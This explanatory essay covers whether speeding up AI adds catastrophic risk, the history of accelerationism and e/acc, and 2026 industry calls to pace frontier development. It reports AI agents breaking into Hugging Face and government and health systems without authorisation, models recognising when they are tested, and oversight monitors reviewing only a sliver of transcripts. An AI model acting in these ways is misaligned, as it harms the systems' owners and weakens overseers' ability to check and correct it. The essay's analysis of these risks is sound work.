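# Speeding Up AI: Who Answers for the Added Risk, and the Debate over Accelerationism

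## What counts as speeding up AI, and how could speed add risk?

Artificial intelligence advances through many separate decisions, most of which look ordinary to the people who make them. An engineer joins a team that makes a language model better at writing software. A researcher publishes a training method that needs less computing power for the same result. An investor puts money into a data centre. A company releases a model a month earlier than planned. Each of these is a speed-up, meaning any act that makes more capable AI arrive sooner, even slightly. If faster progress makes a disaster more likely, each also adds some risk for people who had no part in the decision. Accelerationists, who hold that AI should develop faster or at least that nobody should deliberately slow it, doubt that this is a reason against such acts. Safety advocates, who hold that AI's risks justify slowing, restricting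 or stopping the most advanced work, think it often is.

The four decisions speed up AI in different ways. The engineer does capabilities work (research or engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more), and most of what she contributes stays inside one company, at least for a while. The published method reaches every developer who reads about it, including rivals. The data centre supplies the computing power that training depends on. The early release involves a model that already exists, but it brings forward revenue for the next model and the moment when competitors see what they have to match. Ordinary use of existing systems doesn't require further development. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT as they do now.

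Most of the argument concerns the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, is beyond today's frontier. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI, thinks the companies are very close to something like superintelligence. Zhao wrote this in a comment attached to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed.

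Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. No company can yet do this reliably. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) call the problem unsolved in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, and say the tests for it are becoming less useful. Models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, and standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to misbehave on purpose.

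The worst outcome under discussion is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe extinction as the most extreme possible result of people losing control of highly capable systems. The 22 authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, consider this possibility quite uncertain but think it deserves attention.

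### Whether, how fast and how carefully

People who argue about speed often treat three questions as one: whether anyone should build such AI at all, how fast, and how carefully. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, addressed the first when he told The Indian Express that he wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier development, a view on which a slower schedule only postpones the mistake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the odds depend on how developers train, test and guard their systems, and on whether they go slowly enough to do those things properly. He therefore rejects the usual picture of AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds.

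Rodriguez compares two kinds of rule that illustrate the difference between regulating care and regulating pace. Safety checkpoints regulate care. A company may keep building until its model shows some dangerous capability, and must then prove that it can control the model before making it any stronger. A company that could prove this at once would lose almost no time, so checkpoints slow development only where care is lacking. A speed limit regulates pace directly by capping the computing power any company may use to train a single model. The cap rises slowly regardless of test results, and a careless company could comply with it.

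Care takes time, so in practice speed interferes with it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites former staff who left internal discussions believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in its security programme. Still, a later date does not by itself make anyone more careful, so the risk added by speed depends on what people would have done with the extra time.

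### How speed could add risk

Speed could add risk most directly by letting AI capabilities get ahead of alignment research. Suppose somebody builds a system that could do irreversible damage if it pursued the wrong goals, and developers don't yet know how to give it the right ones. Everyone then depends on luck until they learn how. Faster capabilities work makes the dangerous system arrive sooner. Unless alignment work moves forward by as much, the speed-up lengthens that period of luck or creates one.

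One difficulty for this argument is that speeding up AI can also bring alignment work forward, by an uncertain amount, because researchers learn about alignment partly by studying capable models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not deceive or plan well enough for researchers to learn much from them. He likens studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks current models are informative, and that an extra year or two before the critical level of capability could greatly reduce the danger. This is his judgement, and nobody has measured it. If it is roughly right, a month of speed-up in 2026 reduces safety more than a month did in 2023, so the timing of a speed-up matters as well as its size. However, Chan and colleagues note that AI systems could also accelerate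 safety research.

When AI develops faster, laws and institutions have less time to catch up. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he writes that policy, "and especially legislation", "moves very slowly." AI may help officials draft a bill faster, but it cannot bring an election forward. International agreements take even longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that the systems states use to verify compliance with arms treaties took decades to build, and that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

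The lag is more harmful in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues observe that in computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI and so keep pace with each other. In biology, AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, transport and inject each dose of a vaccine. So the same speed-up may be fairly harmless in one field and dangerous in another, depending on how much of the defence consists of slow physical work.

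Competitors also respond. A company that holds back for a week gives its rivals a week to win over customers, investors and researchers with a better model, as Rodriguez explains, so no company wants to wait. When a company releases a model early, its rivals have a reason to shorten their own schedules and perhaps their tests. A release that comes a month early can therefore bring the whole field forward by more than a month. Amodei concedes this about his own company when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field." Chan and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could also lead to conflict between states, even if no AI system misbehaves. If a government believed that a rival was about to turn a modest technical lead into a decisive military one, it might threaten or attack first.

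The remaining mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic defines its full form as one in which a system would autonomously design and develop its own successor. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better systems enlarge the effective research workforce, because they work faster and a company can run very many copies of them, and the larger workforce then produces better systems. Diminishing returns counteract this, since researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first.

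The balance between the two is measured by r, the returns to research effort. Progress slows over time if r is below 1, keeps a steady pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's earlier central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. If research were fully automated, r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at the present rate would then take about five weeks. These are large assumptions, because the estimates of r rest on limited data, a long training run currently takes three months or more, and experiments need computing power that may not grow as fast as the supply of automated researchers.

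Whether such acceleration is dangerous depends on the people meant to oversee it. Once AI does most of the work, human review becomes the slowest stage, and each hour of it delays more progress than before. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company racing its competitors has an obvious reason to remove that wait. At Anthropic, automated monitors already flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, which is roughly one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer.

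A flaw that reviewers miss could then pass from one generation to the next, because the flawed system would help prepare its successor's training data and tests. Pistillo and colleagues call this a misalignment cycle and stress that it could begin well before AI research runs without people. The cycle is a hypothesis, and Anthropic also allows for the opposite outcome, in which well-aligned models find solutions to the alignment problem that people have missed. Some people claim that speed lowers risk on balance, for instance by keeping careful developers ahead of careless ones.

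### What changed in 2026

AI already does part of the AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI. By Pistillo and colleagues' account, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase as of November 2026. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. The companies supply these figures themselves, and Anthropic admits that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. People also still choose the research directions and approve the consequential steps, such as releasing a model.

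The other change is a series of incidents in which the companies' own agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, accessed outside systems without authorisation. In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work separately on a test of hacking skill. The agents coordinated and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and obtained private information. Two more cases came to light in September, one involving American government sites (CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*) and the other a national health database in Australia (ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*). Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including his own.

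Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worries about more capable AI with the same misalignment, which he thinks could have caused catastrophic damage. His inference assumes that alignment does not improve as capability grows. Speeding up AI makes this more likely, because it leaves less time to fix the fault.

### Added risk and total risk

Total risk is the probability of catastrophe from all sources together. Added risk is the difference that one act makes to it:

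added risk = P(catastrophe if the act happens) − P(catastrophe if it does not)

The second term describes a world that nobody can observe, and most disagreements about added risk begin there. A company that runs a dangerous project may add little risk if five others run the same one, depending on the kind of danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six projects has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the danger is a flaw that all six share, so that any one of them would trigger it, total risk is 1% with or without the sixth company. The company may bring the catastrophe forward, but it doesn't make it more likely. If the dangers are six independent accidents, total risk is about 5.9% with the sixth company and 4.9% without it, so the company adds almost a full percentage point. Judging a company's added risk therefore requires knowing which case applies, not just that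 others are doing the same thing.

Companies' statements about their own role are often claims about added risk, though they can sound like reassurance about the total. Amodei hoped that a company run on Anthropic's principles would reduce the overall risk compared with a world without it. That could be true even if the overall risk remained very high. Anthropic also argues that if a single lab paused, this would mainly change who the front-runner is, which implies that one company's continued work adds little risk. Anthropic has an interest in believing this, and by the arithmetic above, it holds for only some dangers.

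### Cause, blame and liability

The claim that someone adds risk is about causes. A researcher who publishes a cheaper training method adds risk if publishing it makes catastrophe more likely than it would otherwise have been, whatever she knew or intended. Whether she deserves blame also depends on whether she could have foreseen the effect, what else she could reasonably have done, and how good her reasons were. If she published to help a safety team with a small budget, she may deserve less blame than a colleague who published for fame, even if both added the same amount of risk.

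Someone is liable if a court can make them pay. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being to blame, because the law may hold it to account even if it took every reasonable precaution. People can also deserve blame for a reckless decision that breaks no law and injures no identifiable person, even though they aren't liable for it. The agent incidents raise both issues. The agents broke in, but nobody can sue an agent, so attention turns to the company behind it. Evgeny Zaretskov, a security executive, told ITPro that accountability "does not disappear because an organization used an AI agent", because the organisation chose the system and decided what authority to give it. He was talking about businesses that use agents, and his is an industry opinion with no court ruling behind it, but the reasoning extends naturally to the developers. Whether anyone at OpenAI also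 deserves blame depends on what the staff knew and which precautions they had skipped.

Liability law is poorly suited to speed-ups in AI. Courts mostly compensate people for harm that has already happened, and an engineer who makes a catastrophe very slightly more likely has not yet harmed anyone. After an existential catastrophe, there might be nobody left to bring a claim. Any legal check on this kind of risk would have to apply before the harm occurs, through licences, inspections or penalties for taking the risk.

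## Who wants AI to go faster, who wants it slower, and why?

Licences, inspections and penalties would all slow AI companies down somewhat, and accelerationists oppose most of them, for widely different reasons. Some think that nature tends towards more intelligence and that people should help it along. Others want economic growth, fear governments more than AI, or don't believe that AI could cause a catastrophe at all. Some safety advocates would stop frontier development, while others would let it continue more slowly or under stricter rules.

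### From Nick Land to Marc Andreessen

Accelerationism is older than the argument over AI. In the 1970s the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari speculated that the way out of capitalism might be to push its tendencies further instead of resisting them. Nick Land, a British philosopher who worked at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, kept the idea of pushing further but lost interest in the way out. He described markets and technology as a single process that feeds on itself, and expected it to end with machines surpassing and eliminating humanity. (The word also covers far-right extremists who want to hasten the collapse of society. They play no part in the dispute over AI.)

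In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) tells readers to make up their minds quickly, because he expects people to be too slow to deal with the process coherently. He warns that people who fumble the question because they were rushed may lose very badly. Safety advocates similarly argue that laws and institutions are too slow, but they conclude that developers should slow down.

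Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, turned this into a cheerful cause. It began in May 2022 among pseudonymous Twitter users, the best known of whom called himself Beff Jezos. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name parodies effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI. Jezos admits that his first announcement was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*.

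Much of the movement's motivation came from opposition to AI safety. In March 2023 more than a thousand people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter asking companies to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. E/acc's followers found it disheartening that technologists were so afraid of their own work. The founders' views were more careful than the movement's slogans, though. The New Atlantis reports that Jezos and a second founder, who writes as bayeslord, repeatedly said they supported work on alignment but objected to letting fear be the main guide to technology.

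Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who added "e/acc" to his online profile, brought the idea to a much larger audience in October 2023. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, and lists Land, Jezos and bayeslord among his patron saints. The enemies he lists are ideas, including existential risk, tech ethics and the precautionary principle of holding a technology back until there is good evidence that it is safe. He believes markets and innovation spiral upward without end, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that he doesn't mention hundreds of years of market crashes.

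In the manifesto's best-known line, Andreessen writes that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths the missing AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". Taken literally, the accusation of murder is wrong, because murder normally requires an intention to kill or do serious harm, and a regulator who holds back a medical system to test it intends nobody's death. Most people also judge killing more harshly than failing to save. Andreessen could reject that distinction and hold people responsible for every death that a different choice would have prevented. But by that standard, if speeding up AI led to a disaster that more time would have averted, he and others who had pushed for speed would be responsible for the deaths. Someone still has to compare the lives lost to delay with the lives put at risk by haste, and the accusation of murder doesn't help them do it.

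These writers also disagree about what acceleration is for. Land expected machines to replace people. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) says that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence matters whether it runs on cells or on chips. Andreessen insists that machines work for people and always will. A safety advocate could accept his goal and still object that he treats the alignment problem as already solved.

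### The argument from thermodynamics

E/acc is unusual among political movements in claiming a basis in physics. The argument uses two technical terms. Free energy is energy that can still do useful work, such as the energy in sunlight or petrol. Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has spread out into forms that can do no more work, such as lukewarm heat. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* the argument runs as follows:

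1. When an outside source of energy acts on matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy. This process, which the physicist Jeremy England studied under the name of dissipative adaptation, produced life.
2. Futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy are therefore exponentially more probable than other futures.
3. Evolution is a special case of this tendency, because organisms that copy themselves use up free energy faster. Intelligence is another, because it helps organisms to find resources.
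4. States and companies are larger organisms that compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources towards the useful ones, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
5. Officials cannot steer this system well. They see only part of it and understand it through models that are too simple, and their rules suppress the variety that lets it adapt.
6. People should therefore help the process to accelerate, following what Jezos and bayeslord call the "will of the universe".

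The physics is real, but it supports much less than this. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay that checks the argument against England's own paper, starts with a relation that G. E. Crooks published in 1999. It compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy the process produces, and k is a physical constant that converts entropy into a number without units. On a billiard table without friction, a shot produces no entropy and could run backwards as easily as forwards, so the ratio is 1. On a real table, friction turns the balls' motion into heat in the cloth. For the shot to run backwards, the cloth's atoms would have to return all that heat to the balls in well-timed kicks, which is so improbable that nobody will ever see it.

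England extends this relation to compare two states the same system might end up in. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is a sum of four terms. One favours the state closer to thermal equilibrium, in which everything has settled at the temperature of its surroundings. Another favours the state that could more easily turn back into the starting state. A third favours the state whose formation involves more dissipation, meaning that more useful energy turns into waste heat. The last favours the state whose dissipation varies less between possible paths. Jezos and bayeslord rely on dissipation alone, but a living thing is far from equilibrium and takes many steps to form, so other terms can make it less likely.

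Even the dissipation term often makes no difference. Sunlight turns into heat whether it falls on bare soil or on a tree, though it takes a longer route through the tree. The Earth as a whole likewise radiates the Sun's energy back into space with or without life. Mercury has no life, yet it absorbs and gives off roughly as much solar energy in total as Earth does, because it is smaller but much nearer the Sun. To find out whether life will arise on a planet, someone still has to study its chemistry in detail, as they would without the theory.

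England's derivation also doesn't apply to the universe as a whole. It covers systems that exchange heat with their surroundings and are driven by an outside source of energy. Earth is such a system, but as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy. So although the essay finds no mistake in the derivation, the derivation doesn't support a "will of the universe". The essay has not been peer reviewed, but readers can check this point against the assumptions in England's paper.

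The case against regulators is stronger than the argument from entropy and does not depend on it. Large economies are hard to predict, officials work from simplified models, and a mistake at the top of a hierarchy spreads to everyone below. Jezos and bayeslord also cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which holds that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. They infer that society should keep as much variety as possible and let competition select from it. But selection works only if somebody survives the failures. When a company goes bankrupt, people in the remaining companies can learn from its mistakes. Nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe in this way, so the theorem does not support experiments that might end in one. Fitness also means success at reproducing, which does not show whether the winners are good for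 anyone.

### From what nature does to what people should do

Even if all the physics were right, the final step would fail, because the other steps describe what tends to happen and the final one is about what people should do. David Hume objected to moral arguments in general in the eighteenth century on the same grounds, that a conclusion about what ought to be needs at least one premise about what ought to be. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* observes that nature also tends to kill infants, and people have fought that tendency with great success. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines on the grounds that the universe wants the nutrients in her body to return to the soil. Even if the doctor is right about the nutrients, he has given her no reason to go without treatment.

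Appeals to the will of the universe face a further difficulty. If the tendency they describe is as irresistible as gravity, it needs no movement to help it and no regulator can obstruct it. If people can resist it, its existence alone doesn't give them a reason not to.

Defenders of e/acc can repair the argument by adding the missing premise, such as that more intelligence or consciousness makes the universe better. Jezos and bayeslord come close to this when they discuss what follows "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". The argument then becomes an ordinary moral one, in which physics only helps to predict which policies produce more intelligence. But the new premise needs its own defence, because it implies that human extinction would be acceptable as long as sufficiently intelligent machines took over. If consciousness is what matters, those machines would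 also have to be conscious. Jezos and bayeslord reply that unconscious intelligences would lose out in evolution, but they offer no evidence for this, and nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines.

The repaired argument doesn't favour haste either. Someone who wants intelligence to fill the universe over billions of years loses very little by waiting ten years to avoid an accident that could end the project. Facts about nature can still matter in another way. If physics showed that people could not slow AI down, they would have no duty to do so. But thermodynamics doesn't show this, since people have slowed or abandoned particular technologies before.

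### What became of e/acc

By 2026 people who follow the AI debate were asking whether e/acc still existed. Large meetings in London had stopped, and some former sympathisers described the movement as a joke that had run its course. Others replied that it had always been decentralised and that many people held its views without using its name. Nobody has counted its members, so this evidence is anecdotal. Verdon still appears in films and debates to represent the optimists, which may make the movement look bigger than it is, because journalists who want an opponent for safety advocates already know of him.

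Observers explain e/acc's decline in different ways. One explanation is that the movement succeeded, and had less to rebel against after the 2024 American election made Washington friendlier to a lightly regulated technology industry. Another is that AI became ordinary. Enthusiasm for it no longer set anyone apart once every company used it, and the public increasingly associated it with lost jobs and mediocre products. E/acc also gave its followers little to do besides post online.

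A looser alliance of investors, executives, officials and political donors has replaced effective accelerationism (e/acc). Its members want similar policies for different reasons, and few of them use e/acc's arguments about entropy. The alliance has money and organisation that e/acc never had. Leading the Future, an American political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, supports candidates who prefer a single national framework to strict AI laws in each state. Such a fund can succeed even if voters don't share any philosophy of acceleration.

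### Four other reasons for speed

Andreessen makes an economic argument for acceleration. He writes that growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that growth must come from technology. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors keep about 2% of the value their technology creates, while the rest goes to society. If so, markets reward innovation too little, which is a reason to encourage more of it. But a developer whose system caused a catastrophe would likewise bear only a tiny share of the harm, so markets would also discourage dangerous work too little. Nordhaus's figure does not show which effect is larger for AI.

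Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has argued that talk of doom frightens away the investment that would make AI safer and more useful. This is plausible for everyday faults, which companies find and fix as they improve their products, but less convincing for dangers that appear only in systems more capable than any yet tested. Nvidia sells the chips on which much of the industry trains its models, so Huang gains from almost any speed-up.

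Some people who care little about growth want AI to go faster because they distrust concentrated power. They think AI is unlikely to escape human control but quite likely to end up under the control of a few officials and favoured companies, with safety rules as the pretext. Given these beliefs, speeding up AI could be worthwhile even if it doubled a small risk from rogue AI, provided it greatly reduced the risk of such a takeover. David Sacks, an investor who advised the Trump White House on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to capture its regulators. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has argued for open models, which anyone can download and modify, partly because they keep power from being concentrated in a few companies. Some people on the radical left reason similarly, but they fear control by corporations rather than by the state.

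Their worry is reasonable, since established companies often profit from rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. But it is a better argument for open models and strong competition than for speed. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and that would still be true if they worked faster. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power could, without contradiction, want slower progress at the frontier and wider access to existing models.

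National rivalry gives governments their own reason to hurry. Andreessen writes that democracies with weak technology lose to autocratic rivals, and American officials commonly describe AI as a race with China. This argument holds only if speeding up keeps a country ahead, rather than making every country go faster.

Disbelief in the risk is probably the most common reason for wanting AI to go faster, although few people build a movement around it. Anyone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is negligible will see a slowdown as withholding large benefits for no good reason. A smaller group also favours speed but thinks catastrophe may well be likely. They believe that no pause, law or research programme would make it less likely, so people might as well enjoy the benefits early. On this view, the total risk is high, but the added risk of any speed-up is close to zero.

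### Stopping, pacing and regulating

Advocates of a moratorium, such as David Krueger, want frontier development to stop, usually under an international agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals line by line, and that many different goals are compatible with good behaviour in training. They argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could defeat attempts to correct it, so developers would get only one try.

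Yudkowsky and Soares see little value in a delay of a year or two. They want governments to prohibit advanced AI development by treaty and to monitor large collections of AI chips to prevent secret development. Their argument depends on two claims that many researchers dispute. The first is that training will not give AI systems good enough goals, and the second is that developers will not be able to use warnings from weaker systems to fix the problem in time. If both are true, a moratorium follows fairly directly, but slower development may be enough if developers can learn what they need to know from smaller failures.

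Supporters of pacing want to slow capability gains so that safety work can keep up. AI company employees called for this in the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, before their chief executives did. The signatories help build the technology, so outsiders can't easily dismiss them as ignorant of it. But many AI employees own shares in their employers, so the suspicion that safety talk protects established companies applies to them too.

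Amodei joined them on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, his two main reasons were early signs that AI was improving itself and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He also warned that within six to twelve months, without sufficient safeguards, an AI system could be able to direct swarms of agents powerful enough to take over large parts of the internet. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he would use the time gained for alignment, security, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

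To put the slowdown into practice, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. He also wanted companies to coordinate their pace, and asked for antitrust exemptions because competition authorities might otherwise treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as an illegal cartel. An accelerationist who fears concentrated power will see this as evidence for that fear, because the leading companies would be asking the government for permission to stop competing. Amodei would have to answer that the danger justifies an exception and that outsiders can check whether the companies use the time as promised.

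Others want tests, audits and security requirements for AI companies, but no limit on how fast they work. Amodei was closer to this position in June 2026, when he wanted governments to be able to block dangerous systems but had not yet called for a slower pace. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, took a middle position in July, proposing an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and perhaps coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. Regulation without a slowdown suits people who think carelessness is the main danger better than it suits those who think nobody yet knows what tests to set.

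### The replies of September 2026

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed with Amodei on the need to "pace the frontier" and that his company had been discussing it for weeks. He promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. The next day he said OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting.

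Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, replied "Dario is right". Business Standard notes that he also reshared a July interview in which he proposed that competitors examine one another's models before release. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and founded his AI company the same year, so his agreement is weak evidence of what he will do. Hassabis said Amodei's essay pointed to the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for a standards body.

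Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, accepted independent auditors and asked for ways to make the proposals "more than just talk". In the same post he called for faster distribution of AI's benefits across countries and companies, and for a market in which open models can thrive. These positions are compatible because a company can spread existing systems quickly while developing new ones slowly, although revenue from existing systems usually pays for the new ones.

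The most definite promise in these replies was Altman's commitment to evaluators. Evaluators check how carefully a company works, but they do not slow it down unless somebody has to act on their findings. A company could therefore keep that promise and develop its next model as fast as before.

Other powerful people rejected the call or doubted it. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration even as the companies agreed. The Indian Express reports that Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. He evidently thinks each company can judge for itself when to wait. Axios quoted Donald Trump as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. At the end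 of the month he promised never to "stifle" AI, although he also signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside audits.

Sacks's suspicion deserves an answer, because a leading AI company may well gain from an agreement that keeps its rivals from catching up. But people who want AI to go faster have commercial interests too. Andreessen invests in AI companies, and Huang sells them chips. Disqualifying opinions because of commercial interest would exclude almost everyone prominent in this debate, and it would not change the probability of catastrophe.

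### The beliefs that divide the camps

A near-zero estimate of the probability of catastrophe explains why some people want AI to go faster, but differences in that estimate don't explain much of the disagreement among people who take the danger seriously. They can also disagree about how much a delay would reduce the risk. Two researchers might both estimate a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, while one thinks a one-year delay would reduce it to 7% and the other thinks it would reduce it only to 9.99%. The first expects the delay to reduce the risk 300 times as much as the second does, and so has a strong reason to support pacing. The second might reasonably prefer to have new medicines a year earlier.

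So a great deal depends on what people would do with more time. Amodei expects a year or two to help because current models are good enough to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is far too hard for a year or two to help. An accelerationist may expect the time to be wasted or to benefit less careful rivals. Evidence could, in principle, change all of their minds. For example, rapid progress by safety researchers during a pause of several months would strengthen the case for pacing and weaken the case for a long moratorium.

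The camps also disagree about a factual question: whether governments or companies are more likely to abuse control over AI. Someone who expects governments to abuse it will demand much stronger evidence of danger before giving them control than someone who expects companies to abuse it. Past regulation offers examples that support both expectations, but none of it dealt with a technology that might surpass its regulators.

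No amount of evidence would settle some other disagreements. Jezos and bayeslord can see machines that replace humanity as its successors, while most safety advocates would consider that replacement a catastrophe. Some accelerationists oppose banning any technology on principle, whatever the risk, and some safety advocates object on principle to letting a few companies risk everyone's lives. People who care mainly about those alive today will also give more weight to an early cure for cancer than people who care equally about everyone who might live in the future.

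Finally, they disagree about who has the burden of proof. Andreessen thinks that critics of a technology should show that it is dangerous before anyone restricts it. Krueger and others who want a moratorium think that developers should show that it is safe before they build it. Nobody can yet show that superintelligence is dangerous or that it is safe, so whether a person wants AI to go faster or slower often depends on who they think has the burden of proof.

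## How much risk does one speed-up add?

Wherever the burden of proof lies, people still have to decide whether to take the job or fund the data centre. A rough estimate of what one act contributes can inform that decision. The added risk of a speed-up is approximately the product of three factors:

added risk = (change in the probability of catastrophe per year of earlier arrival) × (years by which the act brings AI forward) × (share of that advance that would not have happened anyway)

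The slope is how much the probability of catastrophe rises for each year sooner that superintelligence arrives. If the probability is 20% for arrival in 2030 and 19% for arrival in 2031, the slope is one percentage point per year. Nobody can measure the slope, because superintelligence will arrive for the first time only once. People disagree even about whether it is positive. If it is negative, earlier AI makes catastrophe less likely.

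How far an act brings AI forward is a little easier to estimate, because forecasters can at least model how research responds to more or less effort. The result can differ greatly from the time the act seems to save. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives estimates from a model he and his colleagues use at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a company postponed a pretraining run (the long first stage of training a model) by six weeks but continued its other research, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later. Keeping every new model out of AI research for 14 days would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These are medians with wide ranges. By the same reasoning, a company that starts a training run six weeks early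 may bring dangerous AI forward by only a few days.

The remaining factor depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work. The factor is 1 if nobody else would have done it, and close to 0 if an equally good candidate was about to take the job.

The formula covers only the risk added by making better AI arrive sooner. A researcher who publishes a way to remove a model's safeguards may make catastrophe more likely without speeding up that arrival, so the risk she adds needs a separate estimate.

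### One researcher for one year

Consider a researcher who spends a year on capabilities work at a frontier company. Every input in this example is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Researchers at the frontier | 5,000, all equally productive |
| Her share of total effort | 1 in 5,000, or 0.02% |
| Diminishing returns | Progress grows with effort to the power of 0.5 |
| Persistence | The time she gains lasts until dangerous AI arrives |
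| Share that would not have happened anyway | 1 (nobody would have replaced her) |
| Slope | 1 percentage point per year |
| Deaths in a catastrophe | All 8.2 billion people |

An exponent of 0.5 means that progress grows with the square root of effort. Four times as many researchers would make only twice as much progress, because they duplicate one another's experiments and share a limited supply of chips. Our researcher raises total effort to 1.0002 times what it would have been. The square root of 1.0002 is about 1.0001, so the field makes 0.01% more progress that year. Dangerous AI then arrives 0.0001 year earlier, or about 53 minutes.

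Multiplying the factors gives 0.01 × 0.0001 × 1, or one in a million. Across 8.2 billion people, that comes to 8,200 expected deaths. This is a probability multiplied by a number of people, not a forecast that 8,200 people will die. Her year almost certainly makes no difference to whether a catastrophe happens, but in the one case in a million where it does, everybody dies. The figure leaves out people not yet born, and it is too high if some existential catastrophes would leave survivors.

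The answer changes in direct proportion to the slope:

| Slope (points per year of earlier arrival) | Added risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 in a million | 41,000 |
| 1 | 1 in a million | 8,200 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 million | 820 |
| −1 | Risk falls by 1 in a million | 8,200 fewer |

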